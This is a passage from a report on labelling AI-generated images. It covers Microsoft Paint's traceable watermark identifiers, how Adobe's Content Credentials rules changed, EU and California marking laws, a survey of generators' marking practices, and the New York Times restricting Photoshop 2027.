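Microsoft might be able to learn more, depending on what it stores. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* says the code can be traced directly to an individual user. That is a plausible inference, because Paint's image generator requires a Microsoft account and the server that issues the identifier also receives the prompt. Office Watch adds that Paint sends a reference to the previous prompt with each new request, which would let Microsoft link prompts from one session. It also cites Microsoft's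 support page as saying that the company collects user and device identifiers to prevent abuse. None of this proves that Microsoft keeps a table connecting each watermark to an account. If it does, nobody outside the company seems to know how long it keeps the table or who can search it.

Such an identifier has legitimate uses. Young and colleagues recommend using a watermark to recover a lost record, and an identifier unique to each picture is a natural way to do that. It could also help Microsoft investigate someone who uses its tools to make abusive images. But the same identifier could expose an anonymous activist or a source who sends a picture to a journalist. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* points out that European law requires a machine-readable mark on AI content but not an identifier tied to a particular prompt.

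The World Privacy Forum, a research group that has studied identity in C2PA, notes that not all creators want their identities attached to their work. Under the C2PA standard, companies should let people opt in to sharing identity information. Microsoft tells Paint users that it filters prompts online and attaches Content Credentials to AI images. According to Office Watch, the company's Image Creator support page doesn't mention that the record contains a unique identifier or that Paint also hides this identifier in the pixels. Li examined only Paint and Photos, so the analysis doesn't show whether Designer and Bing Image Creator do the same.

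## From company policy to legal duty: which uses of AI are labelled

In 2023 Adobe and Microsoft promised to mark the images their generators made from a prompt. It was less clear what they should do when someone used AI to change part of an existing picture, and Adobe has since given three different answers.

### How Adobe's rule changed

In October 2024 Adobe said it automatically applied Content Credentials to anything generated with a Firefly feature. One of its two examples was Generative Fill, which people often use on part of a photograph. Unless a user had turned on the fuller version, the automatic record left out thumbnails of the earlier images and any link to credentials the file already had. A photo with a signed record from the camera could therefore be exported from Photoshop with little more than a notice about generative AI.

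By September 2025, Adobe's stated rule was much narrower. In the Chinese version of its help page, Adobe limited automatic credentials to assets in which Firefly had generated 100% of the pixels, such as pictures from Text to image. Taken literally, the rule excluded a photograph in which Firefly had generated only one corner. Adobe doesn't seem to have explained the change.

Photoshop may never have followed the narrower rule. *AI Tool Guidelines*, from the photography association CAPA Canada, lists Generative Fill among the tools that add credentials, along with Generative Expand, which extends a picture beyond its original edges. In June 2026 a volunteer on Adobe's forum told ahweber that any use of a generative tool marks the file. ahweber objected that Adobe's explanation mentioned only a "fully AI-generated image". The volunteer may have been right about how the software worked, and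 ahweber about what the documentation said.

The current rule dates from August 2026 and is the broadest of the three. Adobe attaches C2PA metadata whenever someone uses a "qualifying" generative tool to create or modify content. Users can't turn this off, but they can choose whether to add Photoshop's fuller editing history. Adobe says that "traditional AI-powered features" don't trigger the metadata, but it doesn't define "qualifying" in its FAQ. In the blog post *Photoshop 2027*, Januschewsky (2026), who has worked with Adobe software since 1991, reports finding no complete list of qualifying tools.

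The new rule covers video, audio and text as well as images. Adobe says it also preserves more of a file's history, so that when a user combines several sources in one of its marketing apps, the new file keeps the history of each source that had one, including sources from other companies' tools.

As in Adobe's products, customers can choose whether Microsoft 365 adds a mark that people can see or hear, but they can't turn off the metadata that other software can read. Users decide whether to mark images, usually with a small Copilot icon in a corner. An organisation's IT administrator decides for video and audio, and the audio mark is a spoken sentence.

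### The laws behind the 2026 rule

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes a similar division. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes its two main rules for images. The first requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as "artificially generated or manipulated". The second requires deployers, who use AI systems in their work, to disclose deep fakes, which the act defines as AI content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

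The act therefore doesn't require Adobe to put a visible label on every Firefly picture or to use C2PA. It requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, and its preamble lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods and fingerprints as options. Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The rules also cover open-source systems and companies outside Europe whose systems people use there.

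Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Januschewsky, providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to begin machine-readable marking. Firefly was on the market long before August, so Adobe could probably have waited until December.

A California law may explain why it didn't. The state's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment moved the date to 2 August. It requires generators with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Adobe's new metadata fields match that list closely, while Article 50 has no such list. Both laws require marking, but California's seems to have had more influence on what Adobe writes in the record. It may also be one reason for the identifier in Microsoft Paint,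 although a unique identifier need not be traceable to a person.

The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with Article 50. The Next Web's *Adobe for Slack turns chat threads into Firefly images, video and PDFs* reports, citing another analysis, that the code names C2PA as an example of a technique that meets all four of its criteria. The code also encourages companies to pair C2PA with an invisible watermark, as OpenAI has done with Google's SynthID. A company that relies on metadata alone may find it harder to argue that its marking is robust.

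China acted earlier than either. Since September 2025, its rules have required AI services to put a label in the metadata of what they generate, and platforms to check for it and show users a notice, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026).

### Did Adobe and Microsoft set a precedent?

OpenAI is the best example of a company that followed Adobe and Microsoft. In February 2024 it began adding C2PA metadata to images that people made with DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. Microsoft had already been signing images from the same model for months, so OpenAI could see that the method worked at scale. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have added the metadata anyway, since OpenAI and Microsoft were under the same political pressure and could use the same free standard.

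Few companies outside the largest followed. In 2025 Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators, chosen from search results, Apple's App Store and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for an obvious deep fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then looked for metadata, invisible watermarks and visible labels, and read each system's documentation.

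| What the survey found | Generators (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Any machine-readable mark | 19 (38%) |
| Metadata | 12 (24%) |
| Metadata in the C2PA format | 5 (10%) |
| Invisible watermark | 8 (16%) |
| Visible label that users could not remove | 4 (8%) |
| Visible label that was optional or removable | 5 (10%) |

The five generators using C2PA were Firefly, Bing Image Creator, ChatGPT, the video and image company Runway, and the French company Mistral's chatbot Le Chat. So about two years after the first defaults, only three of the 50 generators besides Adobe's and Microsoft's used signed records. The 38% figure overstates how widely images were marked, because five of those 19 generators marked only some of theirs. Firefly was one of the four with a fixed visible label, though Adobe now says it doesn't add visible labels automatically.

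Marking was much more common among companies that built their own models. Eight of the ten in the survey did it, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 used another company's model, often without the developer's mark. Apps built on models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, for example, frequently lacked the watermark that the developers' own code could add. One company's default therefore does little to get images marked in the many apps built on other companies' models.

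The companies' incentives help to explain this pattern. In *AI Watermarking*, a study of American and European policy documents, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue that marking AI content is unlikely to suit a provider's business interests, because customers may use the tool less. They cite reports that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT's text partly for that reason. Rijsbosch and colleagues agree that many customers want pictures with no sign of AI, but they add that large companies have other reasons to mark them. AI models can get worse if they are trained on AI output, so a company that trains models benefits from recognising it. Companies that also run social networks or search engines may face liability for harmful content, but neither reason applies to a small app that rents a model.

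The claim of precedent is therefore partly right. The 2023 defaults plausibly made OpenAI's decision easier, and they gave lawmakers a working example of signed metadata before the AI Act became law in 2024. But Google and Midjourney announced metadata for AI images shortly before Microsoft did, and the common format owes more to C2PA, which any company could adopt without copying Adobe's policy, than to those defaults. The law is the most likely cause of the biggest change in Adobe's own products, from marking only fully generated images to marking edits too, because Adobe's stated rule had been moving the other way in 2025.

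The survey can't show how many generators have adopted marking since August 2026. Repeating it would be the best way to test whether the law has increased adoption more than Adobe's and Microsoft's example did.

### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

On 24 November 2026 news sites reported that the New York Times had emailed its freelance photographers, telling them not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper. The restriction covers version 28.0, which Adobe had released two weeks earlier, and every later update. According to a report by The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026), the email warned that some features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and could lead to metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated.

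The commentator Brinsa (2026) reports in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* that the email came from the Times's director of photography, Meaghan Looram, and a deputy, Josh Haner. They named no feature and described the restriction as temporary. Nobody has pointed to a Times photograph with a wrong label, so the restriction looks like a precaution.

The Times was a founding member of the Content Authenticity Initiative, and in 2021 its research team built a prototype that traced a news photograph from the camera through Photoshop to publication. The photography site PetaPixel reports that the newspaper still supports provenance metadata. However, it is concerned that photographers could trigger an AI label without knowing it.

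Photoshop's Remove tool shows how this could happen. Since October 2024 it has had three modes: generative AI on, generative AI off, and Auto, which lets Photoshop choose for each area. A photographer who leaves it on Auto may not know which method Photoshop used. CAPA Canada lists Auto as adding credentials, and only "Generative AI off" as safe. Photographers may also use generative AI unknowingly with the Crop tool, according to Januschewsky, because dragging the frame past the edge of the picture can make Photoshop fill the new space with generated content, depending on the settings. Januschewsky couldn't establish whether Relight, a new feature that adds virtual light sources, triggers a label.

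The photographers have a stronger case, however, when the software marks a step that their editors allow than when it marks use of the Remove tool. News photographers may adjust exposure, colour and cropping, but they may not take things out of the scene. A photographer who removes a drinks can from a pavement breaks the newspaper's rules whether or not the software used generative AI, and a label would help an editor to catch it.

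The Verge suggests that even older features such as automated selection, which "may now be considered part of the AI suite", could trigger a label. Adobe's rule suggests otherwise, since selecting part of a picture generates nothing. None of the published tests or reports shows that a selection tool alone triggered a label. But without a full list from Adobe of the features that do, an editor can't rule it out.

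### Labels on work that people call their own

Some users report broader problems. One, ahweber, complained that Photoshop was marking every export, whether or not it involved AI, and naming Firefly each time. The volunteer who replied suspected that a tool such as Remove had been set to use Firefly, and ahweber asked how a user was supposed to know that. Brinsa describes a November forum post by a professional photographer who said Instagram had begun labelling clients' photos as AI-generated, although they came straight from camera files. Photoshop 2026 had told the photographer on export that the file included an AI-generated image. Nobody outside Adobe can tell from these accounts whether the software made a mistake or the users forgot a step.

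Brinsa also tested Photoshop 2027 and found that, after Generative Fill, every JPEG, PNG and WebP export carried the AI record, even with both Content Credentials settings at "None". Adobe's rule would explain this. A forum moderator gave the same explanation for Lightroom, Adobe's photo organiser and editor, after a user found the AI record on photos edited with Generative Remove. The moderator called this behaviour intentional and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for small repairs.

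The damage a label does depends largely on the website that displays it. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" on photos that people had only retouched with AI tools. Photographers complained, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label on edited pictures into a menu but kept it visible on generated ones.

LinkedIn may now make a similar distinction. When Brinsa posted a Photoshop export with an AI record there, the Content Credentials icon appeared in the editor but not on the published post, while a picture from Firefly kept its icon. This was only one test, and LinkedIn says it shows the icon on any image that carries credentials.

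### Adobe's answer and the case against an off switch

Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions when the site published its report, and Januschewsky found that it had answered no press enquiries by 26 November. No later response seems to have appeared by 4 December. The closest thing to an answer is Adobe's FAQ on labelling, where it says that the law requires the metadata, that only generative tools trigger it and that other companies decide what to show their users. The metadata can also state whether AI generated the whole file or modified it, so in Adobe's view a platform has enough information to write a fair label.

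Article 50 of the EU AI Act exempts AI from its marking requirement if it performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter the material a user puts in. This exception would probably cover removing a speck of dust, but it would not cover replacing a face. Adobe may use the word "qualifying" to reflect the exception, but it hasn't said which edits qualify. California's law doesn't seem to have an equivalent exception, so Adobe may have chosen to mark more edits than Europe requires to run one system everywhere.

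There is still a good case for not letting users decide. The forum volunteer told ahweber that an off switch would "defeat the whole purpose". Anyone who wanted to pass off an altered picture as untouched would be the first to use it. Software also can't easily exempt small edits, because an edit that changes few pixels, such as removing one person from the edge of a group photo, may change the entire meaning of the picture. A rule based on which tool someone used is crude, but Adobe can apply it without judging what each picture means.

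People can remove the record anyway, which weakens this argument. Brinsa's BMP export lacked the record because that format has nowhere to store it. So the lack of a switch mostly restricts people who wouldn't remove a record on purpose, including photographers who would be in trouble with their editors if they did.

Still, an off switch wouldn't solve the Times's problem, because photographers could use it to hide the record, and the paper would lose a way to check that they had followed its rules. A clear list of generative tools and a warning before the software uses one would help the paper more. Brinsa reports that Photoshop 2027 warns users only at export, when the edit is already in the file.

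In the meantime, the Times has chosen a rule that is easy to follow, since anyone can check a version number, but it only reduces the risk. Photoshop 2026 lacks the newest generative features, yet it still has Generative Fill and the Remove tool's Auto mode, and Adobe has been adding automatic metadata across its apps since August. One forum user says Photoshop 2026 adds the record on export after any generative edit, while another reports being able to decline it in version 27.8 after using Generative Remove. A photographer who needs to be sure can turn generative AI off in the Remove tool and check the exported file in Inspect before sending it.
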